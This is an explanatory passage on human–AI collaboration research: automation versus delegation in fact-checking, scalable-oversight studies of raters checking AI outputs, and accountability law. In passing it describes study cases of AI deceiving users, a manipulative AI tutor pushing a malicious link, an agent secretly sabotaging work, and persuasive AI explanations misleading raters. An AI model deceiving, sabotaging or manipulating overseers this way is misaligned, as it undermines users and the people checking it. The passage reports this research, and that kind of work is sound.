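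In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiments behind the 2024 review gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out the correct answers. When people received explanations without this feedback, g was −0.31. When they received both, g was +0.30, but that estimate is based on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so the idea that adding feedback helps is still only a promising hypothesis.

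### A curve for choosing what to automate and what to show

A fact-checking service can let the AI decide some statements and, on the rest, show people the AI's exact probability, a rough signal or nothing. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reduces this choice to one curve.

Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, after recalibration. V(x) is the chance that a person labels the statement correctly when she is told x. If the AI decides instead, it picks the likelier label and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The service should therefore

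automate if V(x) < max(x, 1 − x), and otherwise delegate

These are some of the values that the researchers estimated in their experiment:

| AI's probability of "true" | AI decides | Person decides after seeing the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

The AI should decide the first and last kinds of statement, and people should decide the middle two. A person who weighed all the evidence correctly would never be less accurate than the AI, because she could always copy its answer. Automation improves accuracy here only because people sometimes overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

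The same curve determines how much of the AI's assessment to show. Suppose the service assigns one statement a probability of 0.24 and another 0.81. If it shows each probability, people are right 73% of the time on the first and 79% on the second, an average of 76%. If it shows the average of about 0.53 for both, people are right about 63% of the time.

Merging loses accuracy because V lies below the straight line joining the two points. A curve that never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points is called convex. When V is convex, replacing several exact probabilities with their average can never improve accuracy, so the service should show the exact probability for every statement it delegates. Where V is nearly straight, however, merging loses almost no accuracy.

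If a confident AI made people stop looking for evidence, V might be concave over some range, and a vaguer signal would then do better. Agarwal and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which recruiters put in so much less effort with a more precise AI that overall accuracy was lower than with a less precise one.

### What the curve leaves out

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she is told, not on how it is worded or on the mix of cases behind it. For example, if she is told 0.7 for a batch of statements, she must be equally accurate whether the AI gave every statement 0.7 or gave half of them 0.5 and the other half 0.9.

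This holds for a careful reasoner whose own evidence is independent of the AI's, given whether the statement is true. It can also hold for people who weigh evidence badly, as long as the stated probability is all that affects them. It fails if the person and the AI know exactly the same things. In the experiment, the correlation between their assessments was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones, so the overlap was small.

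Even a perfectly calibrated AI can mislead people who have other information about a case. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that people who always trust higher confidence more can fall short of the best possible decisions. Calibration is an average over everything a person might know, so the AI's confidence can be wrong for the cases where a person knows something specific. For instance, among statements for which a checker has found a supporting source, those the AI rates 80% likely to be true could be true less often than those it rates 60% likely.

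The approach has a practical advantage over training a router on past accuracy, because V accounts for how people react to what they are told. The researchers tested this with a three-level signal. Measured accuracy was 73% at the lowest level and 78% at the highest. V predicted 73% and 79%, while data from people who worked without AI implied 61% and 74%.

### The two-stage experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements in the database were true. For each statement, participants saw the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, then gave their own probability. They earned 35 cents per correct label, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning another $20.

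The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, without web access. The researchers recalibrated its internal probabilities for "true" and "false".

Participants were right on 73.5% of statements, and the AI alone would have been right on 73.3%. Participants did better than the AI when its assessment was uncertain, with V(0.5) at 62%, and worse when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69. The V curve was approximately convex.

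The researchers then used it to choose designs and predict their accuracy. In September 2024 they tested the predictions on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each of five designs. The time column shows the average over all statements, including those that no person read.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
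|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Only the share of true statements in their batch | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People | One of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| People | AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People | Only the share of true statements overall | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

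The fourth prediction is the accuracy measured in the first stage. The last is too low, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also a little easier for people. This slightly breaks the assumption about mixtures. All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the results.

### Most of the gain comes from dividing the cases

The best design beat full automation by 1.6 points and beat people who decided every statement with the AI's probability by 2.6 points, so both people and automation contributed. Selective automation without any AI advice achieved 5.8 of the six points between unaided people and the best design. Showing people the AI's probability on the delegated statements added the remaining 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

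This is because the AI delegates the statements it is least certain about, and a checker learns almost nothing from seeing a probability of 50%. Showing the probability would matter far more for statements the AI is confident about, but the AI has already decided those. In this experiment, humans also did slightly less work when the probability was hidden, partly because the second design delegated a narrower range of statements, those with probabilities from 0.40 to 0.67.

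More elaborate ways of combining the human and AI assessments would have improved accuracy little. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to make the best use of both the AI's probability and each person's own assessment. It was right on 75.3% of statements, only 0.4 percentage points more than the best design.

What the human sees matters more if the law or the organisation requires a person to decide every case. In that setup, showing the AI's probability raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. Showing three levels of probability worked as well as showing exact values, so the labels "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true" may be enough, although the experiment used numbers rather than words.

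The earlier finding that the AI did better alone than with people therefore holds only for the designs in which people decided every statement.

### Why people overrule a confident AI

A checker can underuse the AI by overrating her own evidence or underrating the AI's, and the two mistakes can produce the same wrong label.

Suppose true and false statements are equally common. The AI puts the odds that a statement is true at 4 to 1, while a human checker's own search favours "false" at 2.5 to 1. If the two sources are independent, she should divide 4 by 2.5, which gives odds of 1.6 to 1 for "true". People behave as if they raised each set of odds to a power before combining them, when the correct power is 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimate powers of 1.6 for the participants' own evidence and 0.8 for the AI's. With those powers, the checker treats her own evidence as 4.3 to 1 for "false"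 and the AI's as 3 to 1 for "true", so she marks the statement false.

Participants' overconfidence accounted for most of the lost accuracy. Correcting it would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. The overconfidence also shows in how certain they said they were. When they gave a statement no chance of being true, it was true 29% of the time, and when they were certain it was true, it was false 16% of the time.

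Participants also saw the correct answer after every statement, so feedback alone did not solve the problem. Similarly, in Berger and colleagues' analysis, feedback made no clear difference unless people also received explanations. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people's judgements became less extreme after they saw an AI's probabilities, but there was little evidence that they became more accurate.

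A service might exaggerate the AI's confidence so that people follow it more. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of reporting every probability of at least 0.75 as certainty, with similar distortions elsewhere. If people believed the reported numbers, accuracy would be 74.7%, compared with 73.5% for honest reporting. Once they learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, just below honest reporting, because exaggeration gives the same number to cases with different probabilities.

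### Less effort on confident cases

Participants searched less and spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. This is partly sensible, since a search is less likely to change the answer when the AI already has strong evidence. But participants still overruled the AI too often on these statements.

People's reduced effort did little harm in itself. Showing them the AI's probability lowered the accuracy of their own evidence by an estimated 2.7 points on statements to which the AI gave a probability below 0.25, and the effect on other statements was close to zero. Automating the statements on which the AI is confident avoids even this loss and saves the time people would have spent on them.

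### When less information may be better

Radiologists seem to make the opposite mistake. In an earlier study, Agarwal and other colleagues estimated powers of 0.87 for radiologists' own evidence and only 0.26 for the AI's. A radiologist with these weights would also side with her own evidence in the example above, but she would do so because she discounts the AI. Persuading her that the AI is accurate might help, whereas a lay fact-checker mainly needs to doubt her own search. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice.

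*Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025) reports that the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet showing them its assessments did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the assessments helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was uncertain. Moehring, one of the researchers, told Krass that the radiologists treated the AI as a second, independent source, although both had examined the same X-ray. An uncertain AI score could then lead them to abandon a correct reading. Hiding uncertain scores from such users may be better than showing everything.

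*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes grouping the AI's scores into a few bands at carefully chosen thresholds. *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2024) describes an experiment with loan underwriters in which such bands could improve decisions despite the lost detail. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people in that setting had no information beyond the AI's, so full automation would have been even more accurate. Coarse signals are therefore most useful there if a person has to decide.

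Coarsening has limits even in theory. Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, shows that it can sometimes lead biased users to the best decision without losing any of the information's value. But biased reasoning is hardest to correct by coarsening in the decisions where good information would be worth the most.

### What changes with a better AI

Because V describes people's responses, the researchers could combine it with a newer model's probabilities without recruiting more participants. They did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements.

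| AI | AI decides everything | People decide everything, seeing its probability | Best mix | Share people decide in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web access | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With web access, Sol would still hand over about one statement in seven to people, but they would raise accuracy by less than half a point. Most of those statements lie near the edge of the delegated range, where people are barely more accurate than the AI. Requiring a person to decide every statement would lower accuracy by 3.4 points.

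The original gain from people may have been unusually large because, unlike GPT-4o, they could search the web. But they were lay participants checking politically neutral statements, and specialists might produce a higher curve. The new figures also assume that people respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

Unreliable ground-truth labels also limit the comparison. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found that 12 had a wrong or ambiguous label. When the expected gain from human involvement is under half a point, a service needs cleaner labels than these to tell whether that involvement helps.

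## Delegation and assistance when people check AI outputs

AI companies need to classify their models' outputs to train and evaluate the models. A rater might mark a chatbot's sentence as accurate or inaccurate, or read the record of an AI agent's work and decide whether the agent did anything suspicious. Companies train models to produce outputs that raters approve, so if raters keep accepting plausible falsehoods, the model learns to write more of them. If the same raters then evaluate the model, its measured error rate will be too low.

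People find AI outputs harder to check as the outputs get longer and more specialised. AI raters are often more accurate than untrained people, but they may share blind spots with the model they are checking. Research on using AI to help people check outputs better is called "scalable oversight" or "amplified oversight".

Three linked studies have tested delegation and assistance when people check AI outputs. The first, *Human-AI Complementarity*, is from Google DeepMind. The second, by Xu and colleagues, extends it to more kinds of question. The third, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), focuses on safety and collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters.

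| | *Human-AI Complementarity* | Xu and colleagues | *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Is a sentence by Gemini accurate? | Questions on facts, long texts, reasoning and deception | Eight sets of safety-related questions |
| AI rater | Fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro with web search | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Cases scored | 1,918 | 952 of 1,586 | 3,957 |
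| Human majority vote | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Opportunity (only the human right) | Not reported | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Oracle ceiling | Not reported | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Delegation to unaided humans, compared with AI alone | +1.6 points | +0.4 points | +0.9 points, on 3,163 test cases |

Rishub Jain worked on all three studies, so they are not independent replications. He has since left Google DeepMind to start Sampura Research, a nonprofit that aims to build better human, AI and hybrid "judges". A commenter on its launch announcement objected that better oversight methods wouldn't favour safety in particular, because they would also help companies make AI more capable.

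### Delegating the AI's least certain sentences

The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and their majority vote was the ground truth. The AI rater split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict, repeating the process 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. Separately, 475 people recruited online labelled the sentences without AI help.

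The researchers gave humans every sentence on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower:

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI accuracy | Human majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

(The first row is calculated from the other two.) On the 280 delegated sentences, the AI was right about 169 times and the human majority about 200 times. Those extra correct labels, about 30, are 1.6% of the 1,918 sentences, so delegation raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Delegation worked because the AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower on the delegated sentences than on the rest, while human accuracy was only 11 points lower.

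The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the result somewhat overstates the benefit. But a range of other thresholds below 74% also gave better results than the AI alone.

### Smaller gains on other tasks

Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their thresholds on 40% of the cases and testing them on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. People also rated their own confidence, and the researchers recalibrated both sets of scores. They tried four routing rules:

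- One threshold: use the human's answer if the AI's confidence is below a set level.
- Two thresholds: use the human's answer only if the AI's confidence is low and the human's is high.
- Comparison: use the answer of whichever party is more confident.
- Threshold and comparison: use the human's answer only if the AI is below its threshold and no more confident than the human.

On the full test set, the best rules classified about 660 of 952 cases correctly, compared with 656 for the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish this four-case difference from chance.

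In 85 cases the humans were right and the AI was wrong, but one of the best rules sent only nine of these cases to humans. The AI's average confidence on the other 76 was 70%. The best single threshold, chosen with hindsight, would have reached only 69.5% accuracy. Delegating all of the AI's least confident cases to humans would not have helped either, because on 122 of these the human majority was right 35.2% of the time and the AI 37.7%.

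*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a measure of confidence, a way of recalibrating it and a pairing of humans with a model. Even with the best routing rule for each configuration, chosen using the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the humans or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. This comparison is demanding because a service may not know in advance whether people or the AI will do better on a given kind of question.

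When the researchers pooled all the test cases, following whichever was more confident, the human or Sonnet, gave an accuracy of 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 64.6% for humans alone. That gain is a small part of the 12 points that perfect routing would have added. Some routers hardly divided the work. One that combined human and AI confidence always chose Gemini, the other model in the study, and so missed all 418 test cases that only the humans got right.

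### Why the results differ

A larger opportunity did not lead to a larger gain. The tasks in the safety study left plenty of room for improvement, partly because the researchers had looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected one test of finding hidden flaws in code because the model already scored 95.8%. The 12.7% opportunity was therefore measured on tasks chosen to be hard for AI, and a company would probably find a smaller opportunity in its ordinary ratings.

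Poor discrimination explains more of the difference. One measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the safety study, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68. Agreement among the human raters, a proxy for their confidence, scored 0.64. On the deception questions used by Xu and colleagues, none of the 39 confidence measures tried on GPT-5-mini scored above 0.53. Those questions made up 19% of the test set but accounted for a third of the cases on which only humans were right.

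Mixing tasks can also make discrimination look better than it is. An AI that is confident on an easy dataset and unsure on a hard one will get a good overall score, even if its confidence can't pick out the errors within either. Similarly, in the safety study, recalibrating on the mixture reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 4–9 points overall, but the gap within individual datasets stayed at 14–18 points.

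The gains also depend on the kind of task, and some of the clearest in all three studies came on questions that people can answer by searching the web. On one such set, GPT-5-mini scored 86.7% alone and 88.3% with delegation. On questions from the same source in the safety study, Sonnet scored 81% and people 80%, but routing between them reached 86%. Gemini scored 89% on those questions, and adding people barely helped, so the gain depends on the model as well.

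The studies also differ in how skilled their raters were. In the Google DeepMind study, individual raters were right on 75.1% of all sentences in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, after much of the same pool had practised. Delegation at the same threshold reached 90.3% accuracy with these more experienced raters. Xu and colleagues used lay raters even for graduate-level science questions, where specialists could have helped much more.

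### Showing evidence without a verdict

The Google DeepMind team also tested whether AI help made people more accurate on the 280 delegated sentences. The AI was less accurate than people on these sentences, so its help might easily have lowered their accuracy. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the AI's work or none of it. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters, not of majority votes.

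| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.) People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did best when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they over-relied on it and did worse than unaided people. Quotes without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The AI may have found useful sources even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

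Showing people the AI's confidence did not solve the over-reliance. Offering to double their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy made no clear difference to how often the AI misled them. In a "debate" condition, people saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Their accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help. They had twice as much text to read as in any other condition, so many may have ignored it.

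Showing quotes was the only one of nine forms of help that clearly improved overall accuracy. With that many comparisons, the result could have been partly due to chance, so it was important to repeat the test. The researchers did so with 264 people and about six ratings per sentence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the delegated sentences, and the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy on all 1,918 sentences.

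However, this run was open to people who had taken part before. Individually, they were right on 75.1% of the delegated sentences, but practised people without AI help scored 74.1% in the later round, so much of the apparent benefit of the quotes may have come from practice.

The later round also compared practised people with and without help at the same time:

| Help on the delegated sentences | Combined accuracy on all sentences |
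|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 90.5% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| All of these plus the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with confidence made individual raters worse on the delegated sentences, where they scored 70.0% rather than 74.1%. This may be because beginners benefit when the AI searches for sources, while experienced raters can find good ones themselves. In the earlier round, every form of help had also made people slower. A service should therefore retest its assistance as its raters improve, and may end up removing it.

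Agarwal and colleagues likewise found almost no benefit from showing people the AI's probability on delegated statements. In such cases, the AI's sources may be more useful to people than its probability.

### Suggested answers and subtasks

Xu and colleagues tried two other forms of help on cases where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the second, the AI split the question into about nine subtasks and answered each one. People had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 80%, and the AI then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

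The next table counts correct majority answers on the 122 test cases. The numbers for each type of question are small.

| Questions | Cases | AI alone | Humans alone | Humans shown two answers | Subtask method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | 20 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories | 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Logic and language puzzles | 46 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
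| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Spotting deception | 17 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 46 | 43 | 47 | 36 |

Seeing two suggested answers raised individual raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. Suggestions worked well when they were easy to check, for example when they pointed to one passage in a long story. On tedious questions, people tended to accept a suggestion instead of working through the problem. They also favoured the first suggestion, sometimes even when the second was correct.

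The subtask method worked best on questions that broke into separate facts people could look up. Its result on long stories is little evidence about the effect of human help, because the AI answered nearly all of those subtasks itself. The method failed on graduate-level science questions, where several constraints had to be considered together. In some of these cases, the AI was confident but wrong on every subtask, so people weren't asked to answer any.

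The method got every deception case wrong because the subtasks left out the actual question. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to make a user click a malicious link. The AI that divided up the case produced ten subtasks on gardening topics, such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, and none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People can correct a decomposition like this only if they also judge the whole case.

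### Assisted people corrected fewer AI errors

The safety study revised both methods. People now saw up to three candidate answers in random order, without seeing the AI's confidence. In the subtask method, the AI had to explain how each subtask related to the overall question, and people reviewed the final answer. Sonnet supplied the candidate answers and Gemini the subtasks.

| | Human accuracy when the AI was wrong | Human accuracy when the AI was right | Overall human accuracy |
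|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% → 20.6% | about 76% → 84% | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Subtasks, compared with Gemini | 36.2% → 21.8% | about 78% → 89% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

The arrows show the change from unaided to assisted people. With subtasks, people became more accurate overall but corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. The opportunity fell from 13.2% to about 8% with Gemini, and from 12.7% to about 7% with Sonnet and its candidate answers. A company that uses human labels mainly to find its AI's errors could be worse off with assistance, even if it raises average human accuracy.

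For example, an AI assistant gave a user an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male. When the user asked about this, the assistant replied that it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly labeled the reply deceptive. The three assisted raters had a list of candidate answers that included the correct one, but two of them chose a persuasive explanation that the reply was truthful.

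When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of deception questions and 16% of the time on a set about which of two replies a user had preferred. They did not know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so Sonnet's explanations probably influenced them.

The comparison between assisted and unaided people is observational. The groups came from separate studies in July and August 2026, and the researchers have no record that people were assigned at random. Some groups were also small, with 11 unaided raters for the questions about household robots, compared with 43 for the subtask version. Differences between the people in each group could therefore explain part of the change.

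The assistants were also at a disadvantage on factual questions because, unlike the comparison models, they could not search the web. On one set of factual questions, people shown candidate answers scored 26 points lower than unaided people. Some of the lost corrections may therefore come from poor suggestions that a better assistant would avoid. On a set of questions about bias, both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

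### Where humans were right

The content of a case might help identify whether a person should label it, if confidence can't. Xu and colleagues read the cases on which people and GPT-5-mini disagreed and found that all 12 factual questions that only humans got right required a single lookup, such as finding the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve. The AI did better when a question linked several facts. In conversations with a manipulative AI tutor, people noticed attempts to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI detected suspicious links and code. When an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its work, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, and the AI detected details such as wrong payment amounts.

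The safety study turned these patterns into written instructions for a language model, which read each question and sent it to a human or an AI. Averaged over the eight datasets, this router scored 1.1 points below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Patterns found on one collection of tasks did not carry over well to another.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found different patterns in its data. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports about insider trading deceptive when people had judged them correctly, while people made the reverse mistake only twice. In a test of cultural knowledge, raters had to mark each of several proposed answers true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one answer true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one true, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20.

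A router that sent people only the questions with several answers marked true would have gained 73 correct labels on 1,227 questions, or about 6 percentage points, without needing a confidence score. But this rule is apparent only in hindsight, and it depends on a quirk of the test, in which 93% of questions have exactly one true answer.

A service may sometimes not need to find out whether a person or an AI is right about a request's safety, because it can refuse whenever either objects. In one group of household robot tasks, a robot following this rule would have refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted and two that people accepted. It would also have refused 15 safe requests that Sonnet accepted. With Gemini, the robot would have refused only 20 more unsafe requests than the model alone, and 14 more safe ones, so a service would have to measure the trade-off again whenever it changed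 models.

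## Accountability and the handling of failures

All seven designs leave some wrong labels. A service therefore has to decide in advance who is accountable for them, and it needs a way to find those nobody complains about.

### Who decided, and what the records should contain

For a single wrong label, the answers depend on the design:

| Design | Who made the decision | Who could have stopped it | Record needed |
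|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | The checker | A second reader or arbiter, if there was one | Each reader's name and first label |
| AI alone | The AI | Nobody, short of switching it off | Model version, input, label, and who approved its use |
| AI decides first, hands over uncertain cases | The AI on cases it kept, otherwise the human | Nobody, on cases the AI kept | Confidence, the threshold that day, and who set it |
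| Human decides first, hands over cases | The human on cases she kept, otherwise the AI | The human, by keeping the case | Her choice to hand over, her certainty, and the final label |
| Routed team | Whoever received the case | Whoever runs the router, by changing its rule | The router's estimates for both parties |
| Approver model | The proposer and the approver | The approver | The proposal, what the approver opened, and how long she took |
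| Independent judgements with a tie-breaker | Both parties if they agreed, otherwise the tie-breaker | Either party, by disagreeing | Both labels, with times showing that neither party had seen the other's |

An AI can't pay damages or lose a licence, so where the table names the AI, the people who chose the system and set its threshold have to take responsibility. A single decision to set the threshold at 90% settles thousands of labels, so the service should record who made it and on what data. According to Sánchez, one identified clinician is accountable for an unaided diagnosis, whereas accountability for an AI-supported diagnosis is spread across the system's developers, the organisations that deploy it and its users.

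Times matter most in an approver model, as Cigna's 1.2-second refusals showed.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on health data.

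Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Automatically refusing a loan qualifies, but marking a statement false on a fact-checking site rarely would. A lender that lets an AI decide the 80% of applications on which it is confident is making fully automated decisions about those applicants, even though people decide the other 20%. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their guidelines that human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

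The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The German court that referred the case found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

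The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that the applicant would otherwise be left without an explanation of her score. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The ruling matters for any design in which a person decides after seeing an AI's output. If loan officers follow the score in 99 cases out of 100, the company that supplies it may legally be the decision-maker, even if someone else issues the formal decision. The Court set no percentage, so nobody can say exactly how often people must depart from a score before it stops counting as the decision. A low rate of departure could also mean that the score is accurate.

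### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR is concerned with whether a human took part in a decision, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers whether that person can oversee the system effectively. The current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives with this year's amendments, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

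These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, creditworthiness and law enforcement. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that a system on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore keep using a scoring system marketed before December 2027 for years without these duties applying, provided its design does not change significantly.

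The Act prescribes a design for AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This is a hierarchy with three levels. At the rates in the earlier approver example, the AI flags 90% of true matches and 10% of false ones, and each person confirms 80% of the true matches she sees and 5% of the false ones. If the errors of the AI and the two people are independent, the authorities act on only 58% of true matches, but on 1 in 4,000 false ones.

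For all other high-risk uses, the AI Act does not specify what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when an overseer recognises automation bias or understands a system well enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. The Act requires the company that builds a system to enable awareness of the bias, although over-reliance also depends on workload and incentives where people use the system.

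An organisation could at least measure how many errors an approver catches. If it hides 60 known errors among the labels awaiting approval and she catches 24, her detection rate is about 40%, regardless of any training she has had on automation bias.

### The moral crumple zone

A named human overseer can also get the blame for a system she barely controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

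One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Many accounts blamed the pilots, but Elish drew attention to automation that had left them little practice in flying by hand and then returned control to them when the speed sensors failed.

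However, overseers aren't always powerless. A doctor who signs 50 refusals without opening a file could have read some of the files, and excusing her would give approvers less reason to read them. Her share of the responsibility should depend on how much time, information and authority she had. An approver's record therefore needs to include what she opened and how long she took, as well as her verdict. If her employer allowed her only a few seconds per case, the same record is also evidence of the employer's responsibility.

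Another reply is that the law can hold the company liable alongside the overseer. That helps the victim, who can claim compensation from a party able to pay, but it doesn't by itself protect the overseer from a lawsuit or from losing her reputation.

### Oversight duties as a cover for bad systems

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, objects to the oversight duties themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that most assign people a task they can't do, because people struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and neither explanations nor warnings reliably fix this. The duty then does harm, because officials can defend a flawed system by pointing to its human supervisor. He proposes that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned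 oversight. The public should then be able to review and approve this justification.

A pilot in Utah provides a recent test of his argument. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using an AI there to renew existing prescriptions. In April the state's Medical Licensing Board, which hadn't been consulted, asked for the pilot to be suspended. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce refused, saying the program was "already operating safely" because a physician was reviewing every decision. The state relied mainly on human review to justify continuing, before it had published evidence on how well the review worked.

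TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports evidence from the first five months of this review. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. So in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed a prescription that a physician wasn't ready to renew. This figure is available only because the physicians did not merely sign everything. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

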